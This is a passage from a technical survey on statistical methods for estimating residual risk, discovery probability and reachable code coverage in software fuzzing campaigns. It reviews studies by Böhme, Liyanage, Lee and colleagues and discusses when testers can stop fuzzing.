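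Sudden jumps are a problem for Good-Turing as well. The libjpeg-turbo forecast, for example, missed a 12-point rise in statement coverage between minutes 10 and 15. Later in that campaign, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 just before hour six, but AFL had found 4,944 by hour 12. In one of the ten 100-hour campaigns on the same library, the count stayed near 2,000 until about hour 65 and then rose to 2,500.

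Böhme suggests that such jumps can occur when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a specific value that a program requires before it will process a file further. He compares the code behind the check to Madagascar, whose rainforest has many species that live nowhere else. A survey that never visits the island has no singletons from it, so the missing species can't be inferred from its counts. Running several campaigns in parallel offers some protection. The jump had occurred in most of the ten libjpeg-turbo campaigns by hour 18, so a tester who compared them all would have noticed that one was stuck.

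### Why Good-Turing is too low for a search that learns

Böhme expects adaptive bias to fade as discoveries become rarer. In practice, it matters how wrong the estimate is before then, while a tester is deciding whether to stop.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. A campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls to the estimated level. According to Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, the experiments used LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer, modified so that the researchers could calculate the true discovery probability.

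For example, a fuzzer might have generated 100 million inputs and have no singletons left when it keeps an input that passes a check on the first four bytes. So much of the code behind the check is untested that one input in ten now reaches a new path. After another 100 inputs, the fuzzer has about ten singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is 10 in 100 million, or one in ten million, when the actual chance is one in ten. The estimate is too low because its denominator still includes the 100 million inputs generated before the fuzzer could get past the check.

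Learning can also reduce the numerator. After the fuzzer keeps a new input, altered copies of it often follow the same path, so the path soon changes from a singleton to a common one, even if the fuzzer has barely explored the code around it.

Adaptive bias can go in either direction, as Liyanage and colleagues also note. The 2021 study's result is compatible with the forecasts for libjpeg-turbo, which were too high because of AFL's singletons at hour 12. The study is about the very next input, while those forecasts covered the next 12 hours, long enough for AFL to exhaust the surroundings of its latest finds.

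Whitebox fuzzers that use symbolic execution are an extreme case because they analyze the program's code to construct inputs that each take a different path. Every path is therefore a singleton, and the Good-Turing estimate stays at 1 throughout the campaign, even when only one path is left to discover. Böhme says his framework doesn't apply to these fuzzers.

#### Starting the count again

The 2021 study proposed two kinds of correction. One is the reset estimator, which counts singletons only among the inputs generated since the fuzzer last added an input to its pool, or since it added the last few. The sampling probabilities change little or not at all during this window. In the example, the window contains 100 inputs and ten singletons, and dividing ten by 100 gives the correct answer of one in ten. The estimate tends to be too high because a path that was common earlier but is missing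 from the window counts as unseen.

Lee and Böhme later tested the reset estimator in greybox campaigns on eight programs, with the window starting at the latest addition. Its estimates were too low by factors of 100 to 200,000, probably because the formula they give divides the singletons in the window by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. In the example above, this formula would again give one in ten million.

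#### A separate estimate for each seed

The second kind of correction keeps separate records for each input in the pool, which fuzzing researchers call a seed. As long as the fuzzer alters the same seed in the same random way, the results come from one distribution, so the ordinary estimate works for that seed. The mean local estimator is the average over all seeds,

Σ qₛ·uₛ,

where qₛ is the probability that the fuzzer chooses seed s next. If the fuzzer has altered the seed nₛ times and the results include singletons, uₛ is their number divided by nₛ. If there are none, uₛ is 1/(nₛ + 2), the chance of a failure on the next test in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for clean runs. A seed that the fuzzer has never altered gets a default value of at least one half.

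Suppose the fuzzer chooses equally often between two seeds. The old seed has a million trials and ten singletons, and the new one has 1,000 trials and 20 singletons. Pooling the data gives at most 30 singletons in 1,001,000 inputs, or about 3 in 100,000. Averaging the two seeds' separate estimates, 0.00001 and 0.02, gives about 1 in 100. The true chance of a discovery may be lower than this average, because some of the new seed's singletons could be paths that the old seed has already covered many times.

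Liyanage reports that the mean local version of Good-Turing almost never fell below the true discovery probability and had the lowest variance of the estimators tested. But this caution led to large overestimates in Lee and Böhme's greybox tests, where the estimate was about 70 times too high on a typical program and more than 700 times too high on the worst. For SQLite, the average estimate was above 4, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

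Lee and Böhme attribute much of the error to new seeds that the fuzzer has not yet tried. With 1,000 equally likely seeds, a single untried seed adds at least 0.0005 to the estimate, so the estimate cannot reach a threshold near one in a million. Even after the fuzzer has tried every seed and no singletons remain, it must try each seed about a million times before the estimate falls that low, which takes about a billion inputs in total.

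### Predicting when the coverage rate will fall

All these estimates describe the present, but to plan machine time, a tester needs to know when the coverage rate will fall to a chosen level. The simplest forecast extends the current estimate by assuming that all undiscovered blocks are equally rare, which makes the rate fall exponentially. Liyanage and colleagues compared a forecast of this kind, by Anne Chao and Lou Jost, with a new one designed for greybox campaigns.

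They ran AFL++, an improved version of AFL, on each of five programs 30 times, for a week each time, and recorded which blocks the fuzzer had covered in each 15-minute period. Suppose the tester wants a forecast at hour 75, after 300 of these periods.

The method first takes a recent stretch of the campaign, here periods 160 to 300, and shuffles the periods into random order. Each block still appears in the same number of periods, but its appearances no longer bunch together around the time the fuzzer became able to reach it. The shuffled record resembles a blackbox campaign whose probabilities are the averages over the stretch, so the usual formula can estimate the coverage rate from it. The program repeats this for stretches ending at every earlier period and plots the estimates against time on log-log axes, where they lie roughly on a straight line. It then fits a line to the estimates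 from period 17 onward and extends it into the future.

A straight line on such a graph indicates a power law, in which the coverage rate is proportional to 1/tᵇ for some constant b. Liyanage reports a similar result for the discovery probability in the 2021 experiments. For most programs, lines fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variation in the logarithm of that probability. The choice between an exponential and a power law resembles the choice between the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves. In Musa-Okumoto the rate eventually falls like 1/t. If the rate does follow a power law, a tester who assumes an exponential decline will expect discoveries to end sooner than they do.

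In the experiments, Chao and Jost's forecasts were too low on every program except readelf, a tool that displays the contents of program files. For forecasts that reached ahead by half the length of the campaign so far, their average error on a logarithmic scale ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 across programs, compared with 0.07 to 0.9 for the new method. Liyanage and colleagues don't say which logarithm they used, so an error of 0.9 could mean a forecast was off by a factor of either 8 or 2.5. The new method's error also stayed about the same when the forecasts reached further ahead, especially for campaigns longer than 50 hours.

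The new method had little advantage on readelf, where the fuzzer's learning seemed to matter less. On the font library FreeType, it was slightly worse than the old method in the first 50 hours, when it had few periods to use. Its accuracy also depends on the length of the shuffled stretches. Short stretches worked best on four of the five programs, but these are the same programs where the main comparison used short stretches, so the method might do less well on new programs.

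The most practical test was to predict when the coverage rate would fall to a given threshold. The new method was clearly better on three programs, but at the predicted time the actual rate was still typically 1.5 to 1.9 times the threshold, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 times for the old method. A tester who followed either forecast would usually have stopped too early.

The data were also sparse. For two of the programs the threshold was 0.02 blocks per period, or one new block every 12.5 hours. Many records had no singletons, so Liyanage and colleagues added 1 to every count to keep the forecasts from being zero. The method also can't predict the jump in discoveries when a fuzzer gets past a magic number, because it fits a straight line to past finds.

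### Counting runs instead of blocks

Coverage rates count blocks, but a stopping rule based on the discovery probability needs the chance that the next input reaches anything new. A program that enters an unexplored region usually executes many new blocks in a row, so the fuzzer tends to discover blocks in groups. Lee and Böhme illustrate the consequences with an imaginary program that has two parts. Most inputs take a route of 20 to 30 blocks through one part, while a few enter the other, where a route is about 1,000 blocks long.

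| Runs so far | Singletons | Singletons per run (Good-Turing) | Runs that contain a singleton | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 189 | 1,019 | 5.39 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

Run 100 is the first to enter the rare part. It adds more than 1,000 singletons, which raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Run 190 enters the rare part again by a partly different route. The blocks that both runs covered are no longer singletons, but about 500 other blocks become singletons.

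The remedy is to divide the number of runs that contain at least one singleton by the total number of runs. Lee and Böhme adapted it from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who had studied a form of Chinese poem in which several rare characters can occur in the same line. In the example, the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03 at run 100.

The argument for this estimate extends the one for the original Good-Turing estimate. Among n + 1 runs from a fixed distribution, the chance that the last run covers a block the other n missed is the expected discovery probability after n runs. The order of the runs doesn't matter, so every run has the same chance of covering a singleton, a block that no other run covered. The share of runs with a singleton therefore equals the expected discovery probability on average, however strongly the blocks depend on one another.

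A direct implementation would have to store the blocks covered by every run, which is impractical at thousands of runs per second. Lee and Böhme instead store only the singletons, grouped by the run that produced them. When a later run covers one of these blocks again, they delete it from its group. The estimate needs only the number of non-empty groups, so memory use depends on the size of the program being tested, not the length of the campaign. They also showed that about 43% of the blocks can be ignored, because whenever one of these is a singleton, a neighboring block in the same run is too. Ignoring them made fuzzing 1.8 times as fast on average.

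#### How well the estimates matched

Lee and Böhme tested the estimator on eight programs, with 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each. They used AFL++ with its coverage guidance switched off, so it behaved as a blackbox fuzzer. To measure the true discovery probability after n inputs, they generated n more and counted how many reached code the first n had missed. These are the figures from one campaign on FreeType.

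| Time | Singletons | Runs with a singleton | New-code runs among the next n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

Dividing each count by n gives the corresponding probability. After 24 hours, the Good-Turing estimate was about seven times too high, while the new estimate was almost exactly right. The improvement was smaller where fuzzing tends to find new blocks one at a time. A campaign on the image library libpng had six singletons after 24 hours, all from different runs, so the two estimates were the same.

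The difference matters when a tester uses a threshold to decide when to stop. The table gives average times in minutes.

| Program | Threshold | Right time | Good-Turing | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 356 | 7.2 |
| SQLite | 1 in 10,000 | 329 | not within 24 hours | 348 |
| libxml2 | 1 in 10,000 | 444 | 673 | 468 |
| libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 | 565 | 539 |
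| libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 781 | 567 |

A tester using Good-Turing would have fuzzed SQLite for nearly six hours to reach a level that the campaign had actually reached in under seven minutes. Excluding libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, the new estimator's stopping time was typically off by 17%, compared with 127% for Good-Turing.

The libpcap row probably reflects the measurement more than the estimators. The fuzzer had generated only about half a million inputs in 1.6 minutes, at around 5,500 per second. Counting discoveries in another half million inputs can't show that the probability is one in 100 million. The count was presumably zero, in which case Lee and Böhme replaced it with the smallest positive probability measured in the campaign. The "right time" would then be the first time the fuzzer happened to find nothing new, and no estimator could have justified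 stopping so early.

Good-Turing estimates were usually too high, so a tester who relied on them would seldom have stopped too soon. The new estimator lacks this safety margin. It is right on average, so it is sometimes too low. For libxml2 at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a tester using it would have stopped at 57.3 minutes on average, slightly before the right time of 59.2 minutes. A tester who needs a guarantee should therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate.

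Counting runs also improves the mean local estimator for greybox fuzzing, but much less. Its typical error fell from a factor of about 70 to about 33. On SQLite, the new version overestimated by a factor of about 2. On zlib, a compression library, both versions overestimated by a factor of about 600, because the error came from the default values for untried seeds, which are unrelated to bundles of blocks.

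### From new code to new bugs

Even a perfect estimate of the discovery probability would exceed the residual risk, because most inputs that reach new code don't reveal a bug. To measure this gap, Lee and Böhme used four programs in which blackbox fuzzing can find crashes within a day. They ran five campaigns on each and compared the estimates with the combined probability of the bugs that the fuzzer had not yet found but would find later.

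| Program | Bugs found | Residual risk at the start | Relative error of Good-Turing | Relative error of the new estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimp (3D models) | 5.6 | 38 in a million | 1,091 | 53 |
| file | 4.4 | 31 in a million | 124 | 38 |
| HarfBuzz (text layout) | 4.2 | 19 in a million | 3,558 | 348 |
| libxml2 | 6.0 | 7 in a million | 1,190 | 108 |

A relative error of 38 means that the estimate differed from the residual risk by 38 times that risk. An underestimate cannot have a relative error above 1, so these large errors must come from overestimates. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the errors because the measured risk excludes bugs that no campaign found.

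The bound was therefore safe for these crashes, but very loose. Suppose a tester wants a residual risk of at most one in a million, and the estimate is 100 times too high. When the true risk reaches one in a million, the estimate is still one in 10,000. If the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, the tester has to run the campaign 100 times as long for the estimate to reach the target. A campaign that met the target after one day would continue for more than three months.

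Testers can't safely correct the estimate by dividing it by 100, because the error varied about ninefold between only four programs. To know the right factor for a new program, a tester would have to know how much of its undiscovered code contains bugs. A low estimate can therefore justify stopping, but a high one doesn't mean that the fuzzer is likely to find a bug soon. The overestimate also makes it hard to apply the rule of stopping when another day of testing costs more than it saves, because that rule needs the actual rate of finding bugs. With an estimate 100 times too high, the tester would keep paying for machine time long after the expected savings had fallen below the cost.

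For a blackbox campaign without crashes, the rule of three still gives a tighter bound than the new estimator. After 24 hours on FreeType, its bound of 3/n is about one-twentieth of the estimated discovery probability of 59/n.

A tester has more reason to track new code in greybox campaigns, where learning can invalidate the rule of three. But Lee and Böhme's experiments with bugs covered only blackbox campaigns, and their greybox estimate of the chance of reaching new code was about 33 times too high. If the true chance of reaching new code is at least 38 times the chance of finding a new bug in greybox fuzzing too, the bound on residual risk would be over 1,000 times too high.

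## Fuzzing experiments that estimate the total reachable code

Lee and Böhme checked their estimates of the discovery probability by running the fuzzer for longer. A longer run can't confirm an estimate of the total reachable code, because the amount of code reached may stop rising and then start again. The total also depends much more on very rarely reached code, which adds almost nothing to the discovery probability. Because very rare species cause the same problem, Anne Chao argued in 1984 that statisticians should estimate only a lower bound on the number of species.

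Fuzzing researchers want to know reachable coverage, the total amount of code that a given fuzzer setup can reach, because it doesn't depend on how long anyone ran the fuzzer. When they compare fuzzers by coverage after a fixed time, the best fuzzer after an hour may be the worst after a day. Testers could also divide the current coverage by the total to see how complete a campaign is. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage and colleagues examined three ways to find this total: fuzzing for a very long time, analyzing the source code, and applying seven estimators from ecology.

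### Coverage that does not level off

They first looked at week-long campaigns from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. The data covered 32 programs and 11 fuzzers and had taken 117 years of processor time. Coverage clearly leveled off for only one program, the JSON library JsonCpp. For 22 programs, the number of covered branches grew linearly with the logarithm of time, and for seven more it did so after the first hour.

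On such a line, a fuzzer finds as many new branches between hours 10 and 100 as between hours 1 and 10. The same curve seems to flatten on an ordinary time axis, so a tester can easily think the campaign is nearly finished. Unlike the Musa-Okumoto curve, the line can't rise forever, because a program has a finite amount of code. But observing the next tenfold increase in time would have required campaigns of about six weeks. Liyanage and colleagues add that a campaign might level off in a practical time if it started from inputs that fuzzers had collected over many years.

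### Static analysis errs in both directions

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, cannot determine exactly which code is reachable for every program. Suppose a programmer replaces each assertion with an "if" statement that leads to a marked line when the asserted condition fails. Deciding whether any input reaches a marked line is then the same problem as deciding whether the program is correct, which no algorithm can solve in general.

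OSS-Fuzz uses a static tool called Fuzz-Introspector to list the functions that a fuzzer should be able to reach. Liyanage and colleagues compared these lists with actual coverage for 138 open-source projects. In most of them, the fuzzer had covered more functions than the tool listed, so the tool had missed some reachable functions. The tool also listed functions that fuzzers seem unable to reach. In the typical project, the fuzzer had not covered about 30% of the listed functions. But over the previous five months, coverage had not grown in 72% of projects, and the median growth in the others was just over 2%. Liyanage and colleagues therefore consider 30% an unrealistic estimate of what fuzzers could still reach. Five months without growth suggests that more fuzzing of the same kind won't reach these functions soon, though it doesn't prove that they are unreachable.

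A more advanced tool, SVF, had similar problems. It counted 8,850 reachable blocks in FFmpeg and 1,512 in FreeType, but a fuzzer covered 22,555 in FFmpeg in a week and 7,204 in FreeType. It counted 13,712 in the image library JasPer, three times the 4,584 that the fuzzer covered. Running a static analysis for longer doesn't reduce such errors, whereas a statistical estimate should improve as the campaign produces more data.

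### Five programs small enough to exhaust

The seven estimators were both jackknives, three versions of Chao's estimator, ICE and ICE-1. The versions of Chao's estimator were the original, a bias-corrected one, and an "improved" one that also uses the numbers of species seen three and four times. ICE and ICE-1 set aside the common species and extrapolate from those seen at most about ten times.

Böhme had compared Chao's estimates with the final estimate from each campaign, which can't reveal an error that persists to the end. To get an independent reference, Liyanage and colleagues used five C programs from Siemens, with 173 to 570 lines each. They fuzzed each program more than 990 times with AFL++, until a tenfold increase in inputs added no new blocks. They took the coverage after a million inputs as the true total, which ranged from 60 to 190 blocks.

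At first, all seven estimators underestimated the total. In two of the programs, the estimates stayed too low while the fuzzer was stuck at an obstacle and the number of inputs grew by a factor of 10 to 100. Later, usually after 1% to 10% of the testing needed to reach the total, the estimates became too high and varied most between campaigns. They then settled and came within 15% of the total on average, except for the improved Chao estimator's, which were the worst. The jackknives had the smallest errors and the least variation, although ICE and ICE-1 did better on one program.

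The known totals are a little uncertain. The fuzzer covered only 104 of 228 blocks in one program and 77 of 138 in another. Liyanage and colleagues inferred that it couldn't reach the rest because coverage had stopped rising, but coverage had also stopped rising at the obstacles and then increased again. They had better evidence for the smallest program, where the fuzzer missed three blocks. Two of these handle errors that could not occur in this setup, and the third was already marked as unreachable in the code.

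### False peaks in week-long campaigns

For a more realistic test, Liyanage and colleagues ran AFL++ on six widely used programs, with 30 week-long runs per program. The table gives average block counts.

| Program | Covered after a day | Range of the seven estimates | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
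| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| gif2png (converts images) | 486 | 486 | 506 |

Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the lower points that climbers mistake for a summit. Of the 42 estimates made after a day, 38 were below the coverage reached after a week, so they were too low. The other four, all for readelf, may or may not be right, since nobody knows the true total.

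After a day, the FFmpeg campaign had covered at most 68% of the reachable blocks, but the first jackknife estimate implied 99.6%. For gif2png and JsonCpp, all seven estimators gave a total equal to the number of blocks already covered, and the fuzzer then found more. This had already happened with JsonCpp after three hours, when every estimate was 1,095 blocks.

More data did not always improve the estimates. Between hour three and the end of the first day, FreeType's coverage rose from 5,984 to 6,294 blocks, while Chao's estimate fell from 7,456 to 6,836. The earlier estimate could still be right, but the later one is too low. Estimates could also be very high early on. After 15 minutes on JasPer, Chao's estimate was 11,213, more than twice the number of blocks covered in a week. After a week on FFmpeg, six of the estimates lay between 22,685 and 31,047, but the improved Chao estimate was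 75,424. That estimator divides the number of blocks seen three times by the number seen four times. The result can be huge when the fuzzer finds blocks in large groups and has seen hardly any of them exactly four times.

The fuzzer's learning explains much of the FFmpeg error. The first jackknife adds the number of singletons to the current coverage, so the campaigns had about 66 singletons on average after a day. If the sampling probabilities had stayed fixed, the rate of discovering new blocks would not have risen after that. Six more days would then have revealed at most about 400 blocks (6 × 66), but AFL++ found 7,259.

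### Resampling a week of data

The third experiment showed a problem besides learning. Liyanage and colleagues counted how often each block ran during a week of fuzzing and turned these counts into fixed probabilities. They then calculated what a new campaign with those probabilities would find. The fuzzer in this artificial campaign doesn't learn, and the total number of reachable blocks is exactly the number seen in the real week.

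The estimates were still almost uninformative about the total until the artificial campaign had done about a tenth of the testing needed to reach it, because singletons provide little information about much rarer species. From then on, the estimates were within 3% of the total. The second jackknife was the first to get this close on three of the six programs, and the improved Chao estimator again did worst. So if a fuzzer needed 30 days to reach all the code it could, the jackknives would be accurate from about day three.

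This experiment was easier than real fuzzing in two ways. Every block in the artificial campaign had run at least once during the real week, so the campaign had no extremely rare blocks to miss. The calculation also drew one block at a time, so hundreds of blocks could not appear together.

The main practical difficulty is that a tester doesn't know when the campaign has done a tenth of the necessary work. On day three, the jackknife estimates are nearly right if the campaign needs 30 days but may be far too low if it needs 3,000, and the output looks the same in both cases. Liyanage and colleagues recommend using the statistical estimate as a lower bound and a static analysis as an upper bound. That gives a sensible range for JasPer, but for FFmpeg the upper bound was less than half the fuzzer's actual coverage.

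### The same estimators on artificial faults

In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a division in place of a multiplication. A test kills a mutant if it detects a difference in behavior. Some mutants are equivalent to the original, for example when the change turns b × c into c × b, and no test can kill them. The total number of killable mutants is therefore unknown, like the total amount of reachable code. In the species analogy, each killable mutant is a species and each test is a draw.

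Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants*, applied 12 estimators to ten Java projects from the Apache Commons collection. To get a reference, they classified about 100 surviving mutants from each project by hand, 1,016 in all, which took six months. Only 42 were equivalent to the original program, so better tests could have killed about 96% of these survivors.

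The best of the 12 estimators had a confidence interval that overlapped the manual result in three of the ten projects. Chao's interval overlapped in one project, and the jackknife's in none. No estimator produced a usable number for all ten. Kuznetsov and colleagues suspected that the developers' tests were too far from a random sample, so they also automatically generated two sets of tests, one random and one guided by coverage. The average error rose in both cases, by 20 and 24 percentage points.

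Part of this failure may come from comparing two different quantities. The estimators estimate only how many mutants more tests of the same kind would kill, while the manual check counted mutants that any test could kill. Code that no test runs contributes no singletons to the estimate. In the commons-net project, for example, the developers' tests ran only 33% of the statements, and 99 of the 100 sampled survivors were killable.

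Another of their experiments avoids this objection. In Java, programmers write tests as methods and group them into classes, so either a method or a class can serve as the sampling unit. The true total is the same either way, so the estimates should agree. For the randomly generated tests, Chao's two intervals didn't overlap for any of the six projects that allowed a comparison, and the two estimates differed by 29% on average. An estimator based on bootstrap resampling did best. Its intervals overlapped in five of nine projects, and its estimates differed by 7% on average. It may be stable simply because it adds little to the observed count, about 0.37 of a species for each singleton, compared with one for the first jackknife.

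Kuznetsov and colleagues report that checking 100 mutants by hand gave an estimate within 2% of the true value, closer than any of the formulas. This works because the tool has a list of all the mutants, so a person can take a random sample of the survivors. A tester could do the same with uncovered blocks, though judging whether an input can reach a block may be hard. The method doesn't work for undiscovered bugs, because there is no list of them to sample from.

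### Changing the sampling unit in fuzzing

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* proposes the same check for fuzzing campaigns. Researchers would estimate the total reachable code in 32 real programs with 12 estimators, grouping the inputs into periods of different lengths, such as 5, 15 or 60 minutes. The estimates should stay about the same whatever the period length, apart from random variation.

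If the sampling probabilities are fixed, switching from 15-minute periods to hours hardly changes the numbers of singletons and doubletons. A week contains 168 hours, so two appearances of a rare block fall in the same hour only about once in 168 cases. But a greybox fuzzer might run a block in four successive quarter-hours while it explores a new input, and then never again. That block appears four times with 15-minute periods but may be a singleton with hourly ones. A large shift in the estimate is therefore a sign that appearances bunch together, which violates an assumption of the formulas.

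An estimator can pass this check without being accurate. One that always gives the current coverage as the total would pass perfectly, because coverage doesn't depend on how the inputs are grouped.

### Large programs with a known total

The same plan includes a way to get programs far larger than the Siemens ones that still have a known total. The method relies on a correspondence between a program's control flow and a grammar, a set of rules defining which strings of symbols are valid. An "if" corresponds to a rule with two alternatives, a loop to a rule that refers to itself, and a procedure to a named rule that others can use. The correspondence also works in reverse, because a standard method turns any grammar of a certain simple type into a parser, a program that checks whether its input follows the rules.

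Researchers can generate random grammars of any size, convert them into parsers, and know from the grammar which code an input can reach. They also add rules that nothing refers to, which become unreachable code. Without these rules, an estimator that always returned "100% of the program" would always be correct. They plan to generate 100 parsers of about 100,000 lines each and fuzz each one 100 times for at least a day, which would take more than 27 years of processor time. They predict that the true amount of reachable code will consistently lie within the estimators' 90% confidence intervals.

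These parsers branch like real programs but don't compute with data the way real programs do. Unless researchers add conditions that require such computation, a parser chooses each branch by looking at a single symbol, so a fuzzer seldom has to match anything like a four-byte magic number. Good results on the parsers would therefore be little evidence that the estimators work on FFmpeg, but poor results would be strong evidence against the estimators.

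### Waiting until singletons equal doubletons

If the estimates become accurate only late in a campaign, a tester needs a way to tell when that stage has begun. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, attribute one proposal to Danushka Liyanage's thesis, *Quantitative Decision-Making for Automated Software Testing* (2023). The tester waits until the number of singletons has fallen to the number of doubletons. In theory, from then on there are at least as many singletons as undiscovered species, and the fuzzer's learning no longer distorts the estimates much.

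The first part proves the case in which all species are equally likely. Let x be the average number of times the campaign has hit each species. In a long campaign, the share of species not yet seen is then about e⁻ˣ, the share seen once (the singletons) is x·e⁻ˣ, and the share seen twice is (x²/2)·e⁻ˣ. The shares seen once and twice are equal when x = 2. If there are 1,000 species, the campaign has by then found 865, including 271 singletons, and missed 135. The ratio of singletons to undiscovered species is x, so it is 2 at that point and grows as the campaign continues. From then on, adding the singletons to the species found, as the first jackknife does, gives an upper bound on the total.

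The proof requires equal probabilities because otherwise the singletons and the undiscovered species don't come from the same group. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 species of one frequency and 1,000 that are a hundred times rarer, the numbers of singletons and doubletons first become equal when the campaign has hit each of the more common species 2.2 times on average. There are then about 269 of each, nearly all from the common group, but 1,093 species are still undiscovered. The first jackknife estimates a total of about 1,176 species, when the true number is 2,000.

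Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible but expect them to be rare in real programs. The averages that Liyanage and colleagues published for their week-long campaigns give some reason to doubt this. The second jackknife adds 2·f1 − f2 to the current coverage, so both counts can be calculated from the two jackknife estimates. After three hours on readelf, there were about 61 singletons and 89 doubletons, so on average the campaigns had already passed the point where the two counts are equal. They went on to find 625 more blocks, about ten times the number of singletons. After a day on gif2png, both counts were practically zero, and AFL++ then found 20 more blocks. This evidence is not decisive, because averages over 30 campaigns can hide differences between them, and the counts refer to single inputs instead of periods of time.

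In one of two planned direct tests, Attanayake and colleagues will run AFL++ on the same program with and without coverage guidance. Turning guidance off avoids adaptive bias. If that bias no longer matters once the number of singletons equals the number of doubletons, the two estimates should agree at that point. Each campaign will run for a week, or up to two weeks if it hasn't reached that point by then.

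This test assumes that both versions of the fuzzer can reach the same code, which is true only given unlimited time. A fuzzer without guidance may take billions of inputs to get past a four-byte check, so the two estimates could differ even if each were accurate for the code its version can reach in practice. The estimates could also agree and both be wrong, as Attanayake and colleagues point out. The other test therefore compares the estimates with the known totals for ten generated parsers.

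Both plans are registered reports, in which researchers publish their methods before they have results. The results don't seem to have appeared yet, and slides that Attanayake and colleagues posted in March 2026 show only the design of the second study.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), from the same group, tested whether it helps to assume a particular pattern of common and rare blocks. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, they fitted six probability distributions to data from seven programs. The Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, a kind of power law, matched the data best, but its estimates of reachable coverage were no more accurate than those of the existing estimators. Attanayake and colleagues also describe the existing estimates as often too high, whereas the 2023 study found them too low. Both errors occur in the 2023 data,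 depending on the program and the length of the campaign.

A better fit unsurprisingly failed to help, because the error in the total depends on the blocks that the fuzzer has not found, and the curve is fitted only to those it has. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves have the same problem, since both can match the failures so far and still give very different totals.

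## Discovery curves and stopping decisions in long-running fuzzing

Many testers judge a campaign without an estimator. They plot the number of species found so far against time, which gives a discovery curve, and stop when the curve looks flat. Its slope is the current rate of discovery, so a flat stretch means that finds have become rare. The curve may still be far from its final height, though, because how flat it looks depends on how long a period the graph covers.

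### Why a rising curve looks flat

In most of the week-long FuzzBench campaigns, discoveries grew in a straight line against the logarithm of time. Suppose a fuzzer follows such a line and finds 100 new paths with every tenfold increase in time. Its discovery rate at hour t is then 43/t paths per hour, which keeps falling, much as on the Musa-Okumoto curve. On an ordinary time axis that runs to hour 1,000, the 200 finds from hours 1 to 100 fall in the leftmost tenth of the graph, so the line seems to level off. A graph that ends at hour 100 also seems to level off, and the right-hand half of each graph contains 30 finds.

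On a logarithmic time axis, a downward bend in the discovery curve suggests saturation, while an upward bend suggests that the fuzzer has reached new code. A tester can also check for logarithmic growth without a graph by counting the discoveries in the second half of the campaign each time its length doubles. If hours 50 to 100 produced as many discoveries as hours 25 to 50, the growth is logarithmic, and continuing to 200 hours should produce about that many more.

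### What ten times the machines buys

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found the same pattern for bugs, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 programs. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability. They ran AFL for 96 hours on five other programs and for 90 days on libxml2.

They then plotted the additional finds against the number of machines on a logarithmic scale. For vulnerabilities and for crashes, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation. In eight minutes on the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 32 machines found only about four more vulnerabilities than one machine did. Some results were worse than a straight line, such as those for the network analyzer Wireshark, where 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

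Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with an imaginary case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until a month passes with no discoveries, then uses 100 times as many machines (2.5 million) for a month and finds five critical bugs. Under the law, a tenfold increase would bring 2.5 bugs. The table adds an invented price of $10 per machine per month.

| Machines | Additional bugs in total | Cost of the latest increase | Cost per bug in that increase |
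|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | $2.25 million | $0.9 million |
| 2.5 million | 5 | $22.5 million | $9 million |
| 25 million | 7.5 | $225 million | $90 million |

Each additional bug requires about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before. Böhme and Falk also estimate that after Google has fixed the five bugs, an attacker with 5 million machines would have about a 15% chance or less of finding another. This seems too low under their own law. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the machines is 15% of the way to a hundredfold increase, and 15% of five bugs is 0.75. The attacker would then have a roughly even chance of finding at least one.

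#### Where the straight line comes from

For a single bug, the chance of discovery stays near zero as the number of machines grows, then climbs to nearly one within a few doublings. If a program has many bugs whose climbs are spread evenly across the doublings, their S-shaped curves add up to roughly a straight line when the number of machines is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Böhme and Falk simulated this by drawing a random number X between 0 and 32 for each species (here, a bug) and giving it a chance of 2⁻ˣ of being found by one machine. The curve for one species kept its S shape, but with 1,000 species, about 31 became findable with each doubling and the total rose in a nearly straight line.

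The law therefore depends on how common bugs of different sizes are, and it fails if all bugs are the same size. It would also fail for software like the IBM product, which had roughly three times as many bugs at each tenfold lower failure rate, because each tenfold increase in testing would then uncover about three times as many bugs as the previous one.

#### How far the experiments reach

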